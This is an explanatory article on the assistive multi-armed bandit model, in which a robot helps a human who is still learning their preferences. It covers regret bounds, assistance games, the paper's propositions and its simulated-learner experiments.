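# The assistive multi-armed bandit: helping people who are still learning what they want

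## What is the assistive multi-armed bandit, and how does it differ from an ordinary assistance game?

A person who has never eaten durian cannot know whether they like it. They have to taste it, and probably more than once, since one fruit may be ripe and the next not. Anyone who wants to help this person choose what to eat is in an awkward position: the person's requests are the best guide to their taste, and the person is still finding out what that taste is. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turned this situation into a mathematical model. A human and a robot choose together, over and over, from a few options. The human learns what an option is worth by experiencing it. The robot sees what the human asks for and decides what the human actually gets, but it never sees how much the human enjoyed it. ("Robot" stands for any artificial assistant.)

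The model combines the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in statistics about learning by trial and error, with the assistance game, a more recent way of describing an AI system that works for someone whose goals it does not yet know.

### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several "arms", named after the levers on slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards from its own fixed distribution, which the player doesn't know at the start. The player has to balance staying with the arm that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that might turn out better. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) traces the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments, and to Herbert Robbins, who stated it formally in 1952. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and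 Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists ad placement and the routing of data packets among its modern uses.

The usual measure of how well a player does is regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and the player receives reward $r_t$ in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \sum_{k} (\mu^* - \mu_k)\,\mathbb{E}[n_k(T)],$$

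where $\mu_k$ is the average reward of arm $k$ and $n_k(T)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another pays 1 with probability 0.4. Every pull of the second arm then adds 0.3 to the regret. A player is consistent if the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, goes to zero in the long run. Robbins already had a consistent rule for two arms.

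Total regret is another matter, and even the best player cannot stop it from growing. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions on the reward distributions, any strategy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ must satisfy

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\log T} \ge \sum_{k:\,\mu_k<\mu^*} \frac{\mu^*-\mu_k}{\mathrm{KL}(\theta_k,\theta^*)}.$$

The term in the denominator, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly the player can tell samples from arm $k$ apart from samples from the best arm. For the two arms above it is about 0.19, so the player has to pull the worse arm at least about $5.2 \log T$ times, or about 36 times in a thousand rounds and 72 times in a million.

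*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) derives the bound by comparing the real bandit with an imaginary one. The first arm has an average reward of 0.7 in both, but the second arm's average is 0.4 in the real bandit and slightly more than 0.7 in the imaginary one. A good strategy must nearly always pull the first arm in the real bandit and the second in the imaginary one, and the player can tell the two bandits apart only by pulling the second arm. A player who wrongly gives up on that arm loses a little in every remaining round. The chance of this mistake must therefore shrink at about the rate $1/T$, which requires an amount of evidence that grows like $\log T$.

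### Inferring what people want, and the assistance game

The robot's side of the model comes from a different line of work. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind their actions. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the program needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is that they choose well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "demonstration-by-expert". A softer version allows for slips. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write it as

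$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ for a person with reward parameters $\theta$. When $\beta$ is near zero the person acts at random, and as it grows they settle on the best actions. For a bandit, the corresponding assumption is that the human already knows the best arm and picks it most often, with random slips. Such a human is noisily optimal.

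Chan and colleagues give the example of someone rearranging a desk. A robot that assumes the owner is noisily optimal will conclude that the layout it sees most often is the owner's favorite, though the owner may only be experimenting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that inverse reinforcement learning leaves no room for teaching. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is now the standard form of an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which depends on parameters $\theta$. At the start, the human observes $\theta$ but the robot does not. Both know the prior distribution from which $\theta$ is drawn, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions.

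One of their examples, with a few numbers filled in, shows how the human's knowledge of $\theta$ helps. The human first makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began by thinking every $\theta$ equally likely, and assumed the human was ignoring it, would learn only that $\theta$ is above one half. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.04 but signals that the two are close in value, which is possible only because the human already knows $\theta$. The robot's best reply is then 50 of each, worth 50.

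In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called the idea that a person has complete knowledge of their objective "perhaps fishy". Recent work still assumes it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Here $\theta$ is the finished house, block by block, and the human's strategy is a function of $\theta$ and the current state of the building site, so in effect the human knows the whole design from the start.

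In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preference can change from round to round, but the human doesn't have to learn it, because they observe it at the start of every round, before acting. The assistant never observes the preference. It sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward that the two actions earned. So only the assistant needs rewards to learn what is good, which is nearly the reverse of the durian case.

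Lazarski and Fisac also assume the human knows the goal, and their result depends on it. The human wants one of two shapes made of blocks. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only good next move for shape A, while for shape B placing one at the side or on top is equally good. A robot that assumes the human is an ordinary expert can at most double its odds on A after seeing the side move. If it started at 25%, it reaches 40% and builds B, and no move available to the human can prevent this. A robot that expects the human to pick moves for what they convey can identify the shape from a single move, but a human who had not yet decided between the shapes would have nothing to convey.

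*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the user can reliably judge any proposal. It studies assistants that suggest edits or designs for a user to accept or reject. In its model, a large change takes more effort to inspect, so the user may reject a good one. This user already has preferences but has trouble checking proposals against them.

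### The model, step by step

The assistive bandit begins like an ordinary one. There are $N$ arms, and chance draws the reward parameters $\theta$ from a known prior. Neither player observes $\theta$. Each round then has the same order:

1. The human suggests an arm $h_t$, using the arms pulled so far and the rewards they paid.
2. The robot pulls an arm $a_t$, which may or may not be the suggested one, using all the human's suggestions, including the latest, and its own past pulls.
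3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward $r_t$ it paid.

The human's learning strategy is the rule for choosing the next suggestion from past pulls and rewards. The designer takes this strategy as given and looks for the robot strategy that gives the pair the lowest expected regret. Only the robot's pulls produce rewards, so the human's suggestions matter only if they influence which arms the robot pulls.

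Suppose the two arms are mango and durian, and the reward is the human's enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 10. The human has tried neither fruit, expects a 5 from anything untried, and always suggests the fruit with the highest average so far. The robot sees the suggestions but not the scores, and decides which fruit to serve. In the first round the fruits are tied, and the human happens to suggest mango. The robot serves it, and the human enjoys it at 6. In the second round the human suggests mango again. A robot that knows how this human chooses can infer that the first mango beat expectations, though not by how much. It also knows that the human has never had durian, so it serves durian, which the human enjoys at 9. In the third round the human suggests durian. The robot can infer that the durian tasted better than the mango, so it serves durian again.

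If the robot had simply obeyed, the human would have kept eating mango for as long as its average stayed above 5. But the third suggestion reflects only what the human thinks after one taste of each fruit. If that durian had been bad, the human would have asked for mango, and a robot that took this for a settled preference might never have served durian again.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), makes the same point with the example of a morning drink. It presents the model in a chapter called "Robust Alignment", on whether a robot still helps when people behave differently from what its designers expected. The thesis treats the model as a harder version of an earlier problem, in which a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. In the new version, the orders can depend on $\theta$ only through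 the rewards the human has already received, so the robot has to account for how much the human knows.

In the thesis's example, a human likes either tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, minus 0.1 if the human makes it themselves. If the human knows which they like, the robot should wait a day, see what they make, and prepare that drink from then on. If the human has tried neither, their first choice is a guess, and a robot that keeps copying it earns 0.5 a day on average, which is worse than the 0.9 the human can achieve without help. The better plan is to prepare a drink on the first day so that the human learns which they like, let the human make their own on the second so that the robot learns it too, and prepare that drink from then on, which earns 1 a day.

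| | Assistance game | Assistive multi-armed bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the human know the reward parameters at the start? | Yes | No |
| What does the human learn from rewards? | Nothing new about their own preferences | How good each arm is |
| Does the robot know the reward parameters? | No | No |
| What does the robot see of the human? | Actions that reflect the true parameters | Suggestions that reflect the rewards so far |
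| Does the robot see rewards? | Not in the 2016 game; yes in the version of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Never |

### Why the robot's problem is harder

In the 2016 game, $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows that the robot does not, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the two-player game to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world and must estimate it from clues. The number of possible hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. The robot can play optimally by tracking the current state and one probability distribution over $\theta$.

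Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further by using the fact that the human is a "full information agent". Because the human knows everything relevant, the algorithm doesn't have to track the human's uncertainty and can work out their best action directly for each $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports that in a small cooking game with three possible recipes, the standard exact method took 394 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in 0.16 seconds.

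The human in the assistive bandit doesn't have full information, so the shortcut doesn't apply. The POMDP that Chan and colleagues describe has a hidden state with two parts, the reward parameters and the human's internal state, and the robot observes only the human's suggestions. If the human reasons in probabilities, their internal state is a probability distribution over $\theta$, and the robot needs a probability distribution over those distributions. Chan and colleagues ran their experiments with four arms, 50 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. By the end, the human may have seen any of $2^{50}$ sequences of rewards, about a million billion. Even if the human remembers only how many times each arm has given a reward of 1, and the robot has spread its pulls evenly, there are still 33,124 possible combinations, each compatible with many values of $\theta$.

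Each arm the robot pulls also gives the human new evidence, which changes the human's later suggestions, so the robot has to choose arms partly for what the human will learn from them. The robot learns about the rewards only indirectly, through those suggestions. For the same pulls and rewards, it can never know more about $\theta$ than a player who saw the rewards directly, which is why Chan and colleagues call the assistive bandit at least as hard as an ordinary one.

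They trained a recurrent neural network on simulated humans rather than tracking all this explicitly. Such a network carries a memory from one round to the next. In each round it received the robot's previous pull and the human's new suggestion, and returned a probability for each arm. Because the humans were simulated, the training program could use the rewards to improve the network, although the network never received the rewards as input.

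That solution dates from the start of the project in summer 2017, when Chan was an undergraduate intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student there, suggested the idea. They called it "cooperative reinforcement learning" and meant it to cover sequential decisions in general. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the paper in 2018. Its reviewers objected that most of the experiments concerned bandits even though the framework was general, and they asked what the framework proved. Many also thought that the neural network was playing the part of the human. Chan and colleagues then limited the paper to bandits, where theorems were easier to prove, and published it at the 2019 conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI). Looking back in 2026, Chan thought the bandit setting had removed most of what made the original idea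 interesting.

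## Can a robot help someone who is still learning, and what goes wrong if it ignores the learning?

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot that never sees a reward can still help a learner, as long as the learner tends to suggest whichever option has gone best so far. They also proved that a robot that serves an informed person almost perfectly can leave a learner stuck on a bad option forever. Both results build on the easier case of a person who already knows the best option.

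### An informed human is easy to help

Suppose the human is noisily optimal. Each suggestion is an independent draw in which arm $i$ comes up with probability $f_i$, and the best arm, $j^*$, comes up more often than any other. The robot keeps a tally of the suggestions and pulls whichever arm is in the lead. Proposition 1 says that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed number, however long the game lasts:

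$$R_T \le \sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

If two arms have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, and the human suggests the better one 90% of the time, the numerator is 0.4. The denominator, $(\sqrt{0.9}-\sqrt{0.1})^2$, is also 0.4, so the bound is 1.0. The team can expect to lose at most one unit of reward, even over a million rounds.

The proof limits how often the robot pulls the worse arm. The robot can do this in round $t$ only if the human has suggested that arm at least as often as the better one. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a tally is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than $e^{-0.4t}$. That is 14% in round 5 and about 0.03% in round 20. Summed over all rounds, this gives at most 2.5 wrong pulls, each losing 0.4 in expected reward. If the human picks the better arm only 55% of the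 time, their suggestions are much less informative and the bound rises to about 80, but it still doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

An ordinary bandit player's regret has no such ceiling. For the same two arms, the Lai–Robbins lower bound on regret is about $1.05 \log T$, which is roughly 7 after a thousand rounds and 14 after a million.

Chan (2026), in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, called Proposition 1 "rather trivial" and useful mainly as a check on the set-up. If the human knows the best arm and usually asks for it, the robot has little to work out, so all the difficulty of the assistive bandit comes from the human's learning.

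### How a robot can help a learner

A learner's early suggestions may be wrong, and they may stay wrong if the learner explores too little. The robot doesn't observe the rewards, so it can't use them to detect the error. Still, Proposition 2 shows that some robot makes the team consistent if the human suggests the arm with the best average reward so far more often than any other arm, which is a fairly weak condition.

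The robot in the proof reserves certain rounds for each arm in advance and pulls that arm in those rounds, whatever the human suggests. The reserved rounds never run out, but their share of all rounds approaches zero. In every other round, the robot pulls the arm that the human has suggested most often. With two arms, for example, it could reserve rounds 1, 4, 16 and so on for the first arm, and rounds 2, 8, 32 and so on for the second. That makes 10 reserved rounds in the first thousand and 20 in the first million.

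Because the robot keeps pulling both arms, the human's average for each one converges to the true average. From some round onward, the better arm always has the higher average, so the human suggests it most often. The tally still includes earlier mistaken suggestions, but suggestions for the better arm eventually outnumber those for the worse one. After that, the robot pulls the worse arm only in rounds reserved for it, and the average regret per round goes to zero.

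The idea of reserved rounds comes from the consistent two-arm rule mentioned earlier, which Robbins (1952) proposed in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Robbins fixed two sequences of reserved rounds, one per arm, and in all other rounds chose the arm with the higher average reward. Chan and colleagues split this rule between the robot and the human. The robot handles the schedule, which it can follow without seeing the rewards, and the human handles the averages.

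*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) studies a recommendation website that has data on how past visits to a restaurant turned out but cannot make anyone go. Its users may never try the better of two options on their own, because if the first turns out better than they expect the second to be, every later user also picks the first. The site therefore has to persuade some users to try the second. The robot in the assistive bandit, by contrast, can choose the second option for the human, but it has to infer how that turned out from the human's later suggestions.

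This robot explores on the human's behalf and also smooths out noise in the human's suggestions. A human who suggests the best-looking arm only 60% of the time will eventually get it in nearly every round. The robot also doesn't need to know exactly how the human learns. Hadfield-Menell points out that one strategy works for every learner who meets the condition, which makes the help fairly robust.

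It may be very slow, though, since consistency only concerns the long run. Suppose there are two arms, the human suggests the current favorite 60% of the time, and the worse arm is the favorite for the first thousand rounds. By then, that arm leads by about 200 suggestions. Once the human's opinion changes, the lead shrinks by about 0.2 suggestions a round, so the robot needs about another thousand rounds to catch up with the human's new opinion.

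### When the robot takes a learner for an expert

Without the reserved rounds, this robot is the one from Proposition 1, which always pulls the arm the human has suggested most often. The team is consistent whenever the human suggests the truly best arm most often (Proposition 3). If the human is a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm that looks best so far, the same robot makes the team inconsistent on some bandits (Proposition 4). Chan considers this the paper's main result.

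The proof uses a "1½-arm" bandit, in which the human already knows the value of one arm. Suppose the known arm pays 0.4. The unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, but the human starts out thinking that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the tally is tied, the robot goes with the latest suggestion. The game can then go wrong almost at once:

1. The human expects 0.5 from the unknown arm, which is more than 0.4, and suggests it. The robot pulls it. With probability 0.2 it pays nothing, and the human's estimate drops to 1/3.
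2. The known arm now looks better, so the human suggests it. The tally is one suggestion each, and the robot pulls the known arm.
3. This pull gives the human no information about the unknown arm, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the human suggests the known arm again. It now leads the tally by two to one, and its lead grows by one in every later round.

In at least a fifth of games, the team loses 0.4 per round from round 2 onward, so the average regret per round never falls below about 0.08, however long the game lasts.

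With or without a robot, the same greedy learner would choose the known arm for good after an initial failure. They would get stuck slightly more often alone, in about 21% of games, because a run of failures after a good start can also put them off (assuming they stay with the unknown arm when the two look equal). The robot happens to prevent most of these later cases because it keeps pulling the unknown arm until the suggestions for the known one catch up. Proposition 4 therefore shows that this robot fails to fix a problem that another robot could fix, not that it makes a greedy learner worse off. Under the schedule of Proposition 2, the human would eventually try the unknown arm again, with an 80% chance of success. One success would raise their estimate from 1/3 to 1/2, and they would go back to suggesting the better arm.

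Greedy learners get stuck in a wide range of problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) begins with a textbook case. A learner tries each arm once, happens to get 0 from the best arm and 1 from another, and never returns to the best arm. The paper then shows that, for any finite set of possible reward patterns, a greedy learner avoids getting stuck exactly when knowing the average reward of any inferior arm is enough to prove that the arm is inferior. The 1½-arm bandit doesn't meet this condition, since an arm with an average reward of 0.4 could well be the better of the two. If the human knew that the two averages add up to 1.2, an average of 0.4 for one arm would reveal 0.8 for the other, and being greedy would do no lasting harm.

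In a variant of the tea-or-coffee example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the human can make either drink without penalty but expects −1 from one they haven't tried. Even the wrong drink is worth 0, which is better than −1, so they keep making whichever they happened to try first, and half the time it is the wrong one. A robot can fix this by serving both drinks once. The human can then compare them fairly, and the robot can learn which one they prefer from what they make next.

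A robot that always follows the tally can also hurt a learner who would have recovered alone. Suppose the human in the 1½-arm example suggests a random arm one time in ten. Alone, after a bad first experience, they would try the unknown arm again within about twenty rounds on average and eventually discover that it is better. With the robot, their occasional requests for the unknown arm rarely win the tally. Once the robot has pulled the known arm in round 2, there is a 90% chance that it will never pull the unknown one again. Ignoring rare suggestions is right when the human is informed, because those suggestions are mistakes, but for this learner they are the only source of new information. Chan's review likewise concludes from Proposition 4 that a robot that ignores the learning process may prevent the human from learning what they like.

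### What happened with simulated learners

The propositions concern endless games and simple robots. The simulations with four arms and 50 rounds show what happens in short games with a better robot. For every new game, Chan and colleagues drew each arm's success probability, its chance of paying 1 instead of 0, at random. They used five learning strategies:

- An ε-greedy learner suggests the arm with the best average so far, except that one time in ten it suggests a random arm.
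- Win-stay-lose-shift repeats the last arm pulled if it paid and otherwise switches at random.
- Thompson sampling suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far.
- The upper-credible-limit strategy (UCL) ranks the arms by an optimistic estimate of their value and adds some random noise. Its designers meant it as a model of how people play bandits.
- The Gittins index strategy is the optimal way to play an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less.

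The sixth simulated human was an informed baseline, who knew the best arm and suggested a random one 10% of the time.

In the first experiment, an observer watched a learner's first five choices without helping or seeing the rewards, then tried to infer the four success probabilities. This is the inverse bandit problem. Chan and colleagues compared an observer who knew the learner's strategy with one who assumed the learner was the informed baseline. They measured the log of the probability density each observer assigned to the true values. An observer starts by considering all values equally likely, which gives a log-density of 0, so a negative number means that watching the learner left the observer worse informed than before.

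In the second experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each of the six humans. They used proximal policy optimization, which repeatedly adjusts a network in small steps to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Each robot trained for 100 iterations, with 5,000 simulated games in each. The researchers then measured how much the robots raised or lowered the reward over 50 rounds, compared with leaving the human alone.

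| Simulated human | Log-density of true rewards, correct model | Log-density, assuming an informed human | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, assuming an informed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
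| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed baseline | 1.55 | same model | +1.46 | same model |

For every learner, the observer with the correct model assigned the truth a higher density than the observer with the wrong model did. The wrong model produced negative values for ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCL. The paper's text names only the first two, but its table shows the lowest value for UCL. Even with the correct model, the observer learned almost nothing from the first five choices made by Thompson sampling and UCL.

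With the correct model, the robots helped every learner except the Gittins one, which already plays so well that there is little to improve. A perfect robot could not have made that learner worse off, because it could always have followed the learner's suggestions. Hadfield-Menell attributes the loss of 0.71 to the training method, whose estimates of how to improve the network were too noisy to find such small gains.

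The robot that assumed an informed human did worse than no help for every learner except UCL. The best of the four arms yields an average reward of about 40 over 50 rounds, so the ε-greedy learner's loss of 3.95 is about a tenth of the available reward. The same robot worked well for the informed human it was built for. That baseline loses about 1.5 per game through its random suggestions, and the robot recovered 1.46 of that.

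The ε-greedy learner probably lost most because its random suggestions are its only deliberate exploration, and they look just like an informed human's mistakes. UCL also chooses with some randomness, but much of its exploration comes from its optimistic estimates. That may be why a robot that filters out noise could still help UCL, even though the wrong model gave the worst inferences about UCL's rewards.

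These results show that a useful assistant for a learner exists, but not how to build one for a real person. The training program needed a simulated copy of the human that it could run half a million times. Chan writes in the review that this kind of black-box optimization "completely sidesteps" the question of how to build learning into practical algorithms. Chan also regrets that the paper did not do more to show that the trained robots were optimal. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Chan recalls running a standard POMDP solver for hours at the time to confirm that the networks had found the best strategy in some of the environments.

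### What the robot does when it can act first

In the basic model, the robot gets a suggestion in every round without giving up its own pull, so we can't tell from its pulls when it is gathering information and when it is using it. Chan and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which the robot moves first. It either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one, and it sees the human's choice only in the second case. Letting the human pull may waste the round if the human is still experimenting or choosing at random.

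In another variant, the human and the robot take turns. This can be harder, because the robot must act in early rounds, when it knows little, and the human still acts in late rounds, when a random choice can only hurt. In both variants, the trained robots reduced the regret of the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners. In almost every case, a robot that assumed the human was already informed was worse than no help.

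When the robot could act first, training produced a three-stage strategy. The robot first pulled all the arms about equally often, which gave the human a fair idea of each. It then watched which arm the human chose, and pulled that arm itself for the remaining rounds. The best plan for the tea-or-coffee drinker follows the same order. A robot trained with the informed human skipped the first stage, since that human had nothing to learn from trying the arms.

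## Why can a worse learner be easier to help?

Win-stay-lose-shift is a crude way to learn, but it gained the most from a robot's help among the five simulated learners. A person who follows it stays with an arm that just gave a reward and leaves one that didn't, however well that arm had done before. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can turn this person's suggestions into the best possible play. The robot needs suggestions that reveal what the human has experienced, and a better learner's suggestions may reveal less of this.

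### A poor strategy on its own

Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. A human playing alone leaves the better arm after a fifth of its pulls and the worse arm after three fifths, so they stay on the better arm three times as long on average and spend a quarter of all rounds on the worse one. Each of those rounds lowers expected reward by 0.4, so the average loss is 0.1 per round and never shrinks.

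After a thousand rounds the human has lost about 100, while the Lai–Robbins bound for these arms is about 7. Even an ε-greedy learner who suggests a random arm one time in ten does better in the long run. Once their averages are accurate, they choose the worse arm in 5% of rounds and lose 0.02 per round. Robbins analysed win-stay-lose-shift for two coins and found that its long-run loss can reach 0.172 per round. This worst case occurs when one coin never pays and the other pays about 59% of the time.

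### How a robot can recover the rewards

The strategy's short memory makes it easy to read. If the human suggests the arm that the robot has just pulled, that pull paid. If they suggest any other arm, it didn't. In this example with four fruits, the human either enjoys a fruit or doesn't:

| Round | Human suggests | What the robot infers | Robot serves | Does the human enjoy it? (hidden from the robot) |
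|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mango | Nothing yet | Mango | Yes |
| 2 | Mango | The mango was a success | Durian | No |
| 3 | Papaya | The durian was a failure | Mango | No |
| 4 | Durian | The second mango was a failure | Papaya | Yes |

By round 4 the robot knows that the human liked mango once in two tries and disliked durian the only time they tried it. An ordinary bandit player who saw every reward would know the same. The human's request for durian is bad advice, since they disliked it two rounds earlier, but the robot doesn't have to follow it. The robot uses the request only to learn whether the human liked the last mango, then serves a fruit they haven't tried.

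When rewards are 0 or 1 and the human plays win-stay-lose-shift, the robot knows all earlier rewards before each pull, so it can run any bandit algorithm. The human only has to react to the latest reward, because the robot does the remembering and calculating. The best robot therefore achieves the same regret as the best player of an ordinary bandit (Proposition 5).

A learner with a better memory can be harder for the robot to learn from. If mango has a much higher average than the other options, a greedy learner asks for mango after a good one and also after a bad one, so the robot can't tell from the request whether the last mango was good.

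Win-stay-lose-shift doesn't satisfy the condition of Proposition 2, which requires the human to suggest the arm with the best average more often than any other. Suppose two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. After the robot pulls the better arm, the human suggests the other one 60% of the time. A robot that follows the tally of suggestions, as in Proposition 2, would keep switching arms, because most new suggestions are for whichever arm is behind. It would pull the worse arm in a quarter of all rounds, for a loss of 0.05 per round. A robot that decodes the rewards avoids this problem, so the condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient but not necessary for successful help.

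The human's suggestions can help the robot even if they don't resemble attempts to choose well. Chan and colleagues also describe a purely communicative human, who suggests arm 0 after a reward of 0 and arm 1 after a reward of 1. Without a robot, a person who followed this rule with four arms would never try two of them. With the right robot, they do as well as the win-stay-lose-shift player.

### How much information the robot needs

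These two strategies reveal every reward, which is more than a robot needs. Proposition 6 gives a minimum for any strategy, in terms of the mutual information between the human's suggestions and the identity of the best arm. It relies on Fano's inequality, an information-theoretic tool for proving that a task is impossible. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) calls it arguably the most versatile and widespread tool of this kind.

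If each of $N$ arms is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot pulls a suboptimal arm in round $t$. Now imagine someone who has seen all the suggestions and the robot's pull, and count how many more bits they would need to identify the best arm:

1. They need to know whether the robot's choice was right. This takes at most $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, which is never more than 1.
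2. If the robot was wrong, they need to know which of the other $N-1$ arms is best. This takes at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits, and it happens with probability $p$.

The suggestions must already have supplied the rest:

$$I(j^*; h_1,\dots,h_t) \ge \log_2 N - H_2(p) - p\log_2(N-1).$$

Chan and colleagues simplify this by replacing $H_2(p)$ with 1 and $\log_2(N-1)$ with $\log_2 N$, which gives

$$I(j^*; h_1,\dots,h_t) \ge (1-p)\log_2 N - 1.$$

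For four arms and a 10% error rate, the simplified bound requires 0.8 bits, while the full inequality requires $2 - 0.47 - 0.16$, or about 1.37 bits. For two arms, the simplified bound is $-p$, which rules nothing out because information is never negative, but the full inequality still requires about 0.53 bits at the same error rate.

Low regret requires more information as the game goes on. Chan and colleagues argue that for regret to grow only logarithmically, the chance of a wrong pull in round $t$ must be at most $C/t$ for some constant $C$. This needn't hold in every round, since a robot that reserves rounds for exploration is certain to pull a worse arm in some of them. But such rounds must become rare, and in the others the robot must be almost sure of the best arm. With four arms, the lower bound on information from the full inequality then approaches 2 bits, while the bound from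 the simplified one approaches only 1.

By Corollary 7, the suggestions must carry at least as much information about the human's observations, meaning past pulls and their rewards. The human learns about the best arm only from these observations, so the suggestions can't reveal more about the best arm than about the observations. A human who always suggests the same arm, or picks one at random, regardless of past rewards, gives the robot no information about which arm is best.

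The amount of information the robot gets also depends on which arms it pulls. Suppose it serves a win-stay-lose-shift human nothing but mango. After enough rounds, it can estimate mango's success rate almost exactly, but it has learned nothing about the other three fruits. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, this gives it, on average, only about a third of a bit of information about which fruit is best, compared with the 1.37 bits above. The robot has to let the human sample every arm, including arms that look bad. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues note that a robot that always pulls the arm that currently seems best can't achieve logarithmic regret.

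### What the simulations showed

In the experiments with four arms and 50 rounds, a trained robot cut the win-stay-lose-shift learner's average regret from a little over 7 to 3.5. The best unaided learner, the Gittins index strategy, had a regret of 3.2. Proposition 5 implies that a perfect robot would have done at least as well as the Gittins learner, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their approximate training method. In a sample game they show, the robot's pulls were almost identical to those of the Gittins strategy.

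They then tested whether teams do better when the human's suggestions reveal more about which arm is best. For a range of human strategies, they measured the mutual information between the best arm and the human's first five suggestions, and compared it with the team's regret. The correlation was −0.82 across twelve data points, so strategies that revealed more tended to have lower regret with help.

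Most of these strategies were variants of ε-greedy or Thompson sampling. The ε-greedy learners made random suggestions 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. Thompson sampling normally draws one random estimate of each arm's value from the human's beliefs and suggests the arm with the highest estimate. Chan and colleagues made it less random by averaging several draws per arm. In both groups, the less random learners tended to be easier to help.

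The ε-greedy group is perhaps the best evidence that a worse learner can be easier to help. Chan and colleagues had their standard learner choose at random 10% of the time because that rate performed best in a search over possible values. The less random versions probably did worse alone because they explored less, but the robot could explore for them. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because variants of the same strategy aren't independent cases and changing a learner's randomness changes more than the information in their suggestions.

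*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* reports a similar pattern for the AI agent. In its experiments, people played bandits with various AI agents, and how well an agent played alone did not necessarily correlate with how well the team played.

### When the signal is less clear

Proposition 5 depends on rewards being either 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the human rates each fruit from 0 to 10 and counts anything above 5 as a win. Mango always gets a 6. Durian gets a 10 half the time and a 4 otherwise, for an average of 7. Mango always wins and durian wins only half the time, so the robot would settle on mango even though durian has the higher average rating.

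*Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2021) suggests a partial remedy. It studies a learner that chooses arms while simple devices pull them and report the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a device can send a single random bit, which is 1 with probability equal to the reward. The average of these bits is the arm's average reward, and a standard bandit algorithm keeps the same regret bound up to a constant factor. In the fruit example, the human would treat a 6 as a win 60% of the time. Mango would then win 60% of the time and durian 70%, so the robot would rank them correctly.

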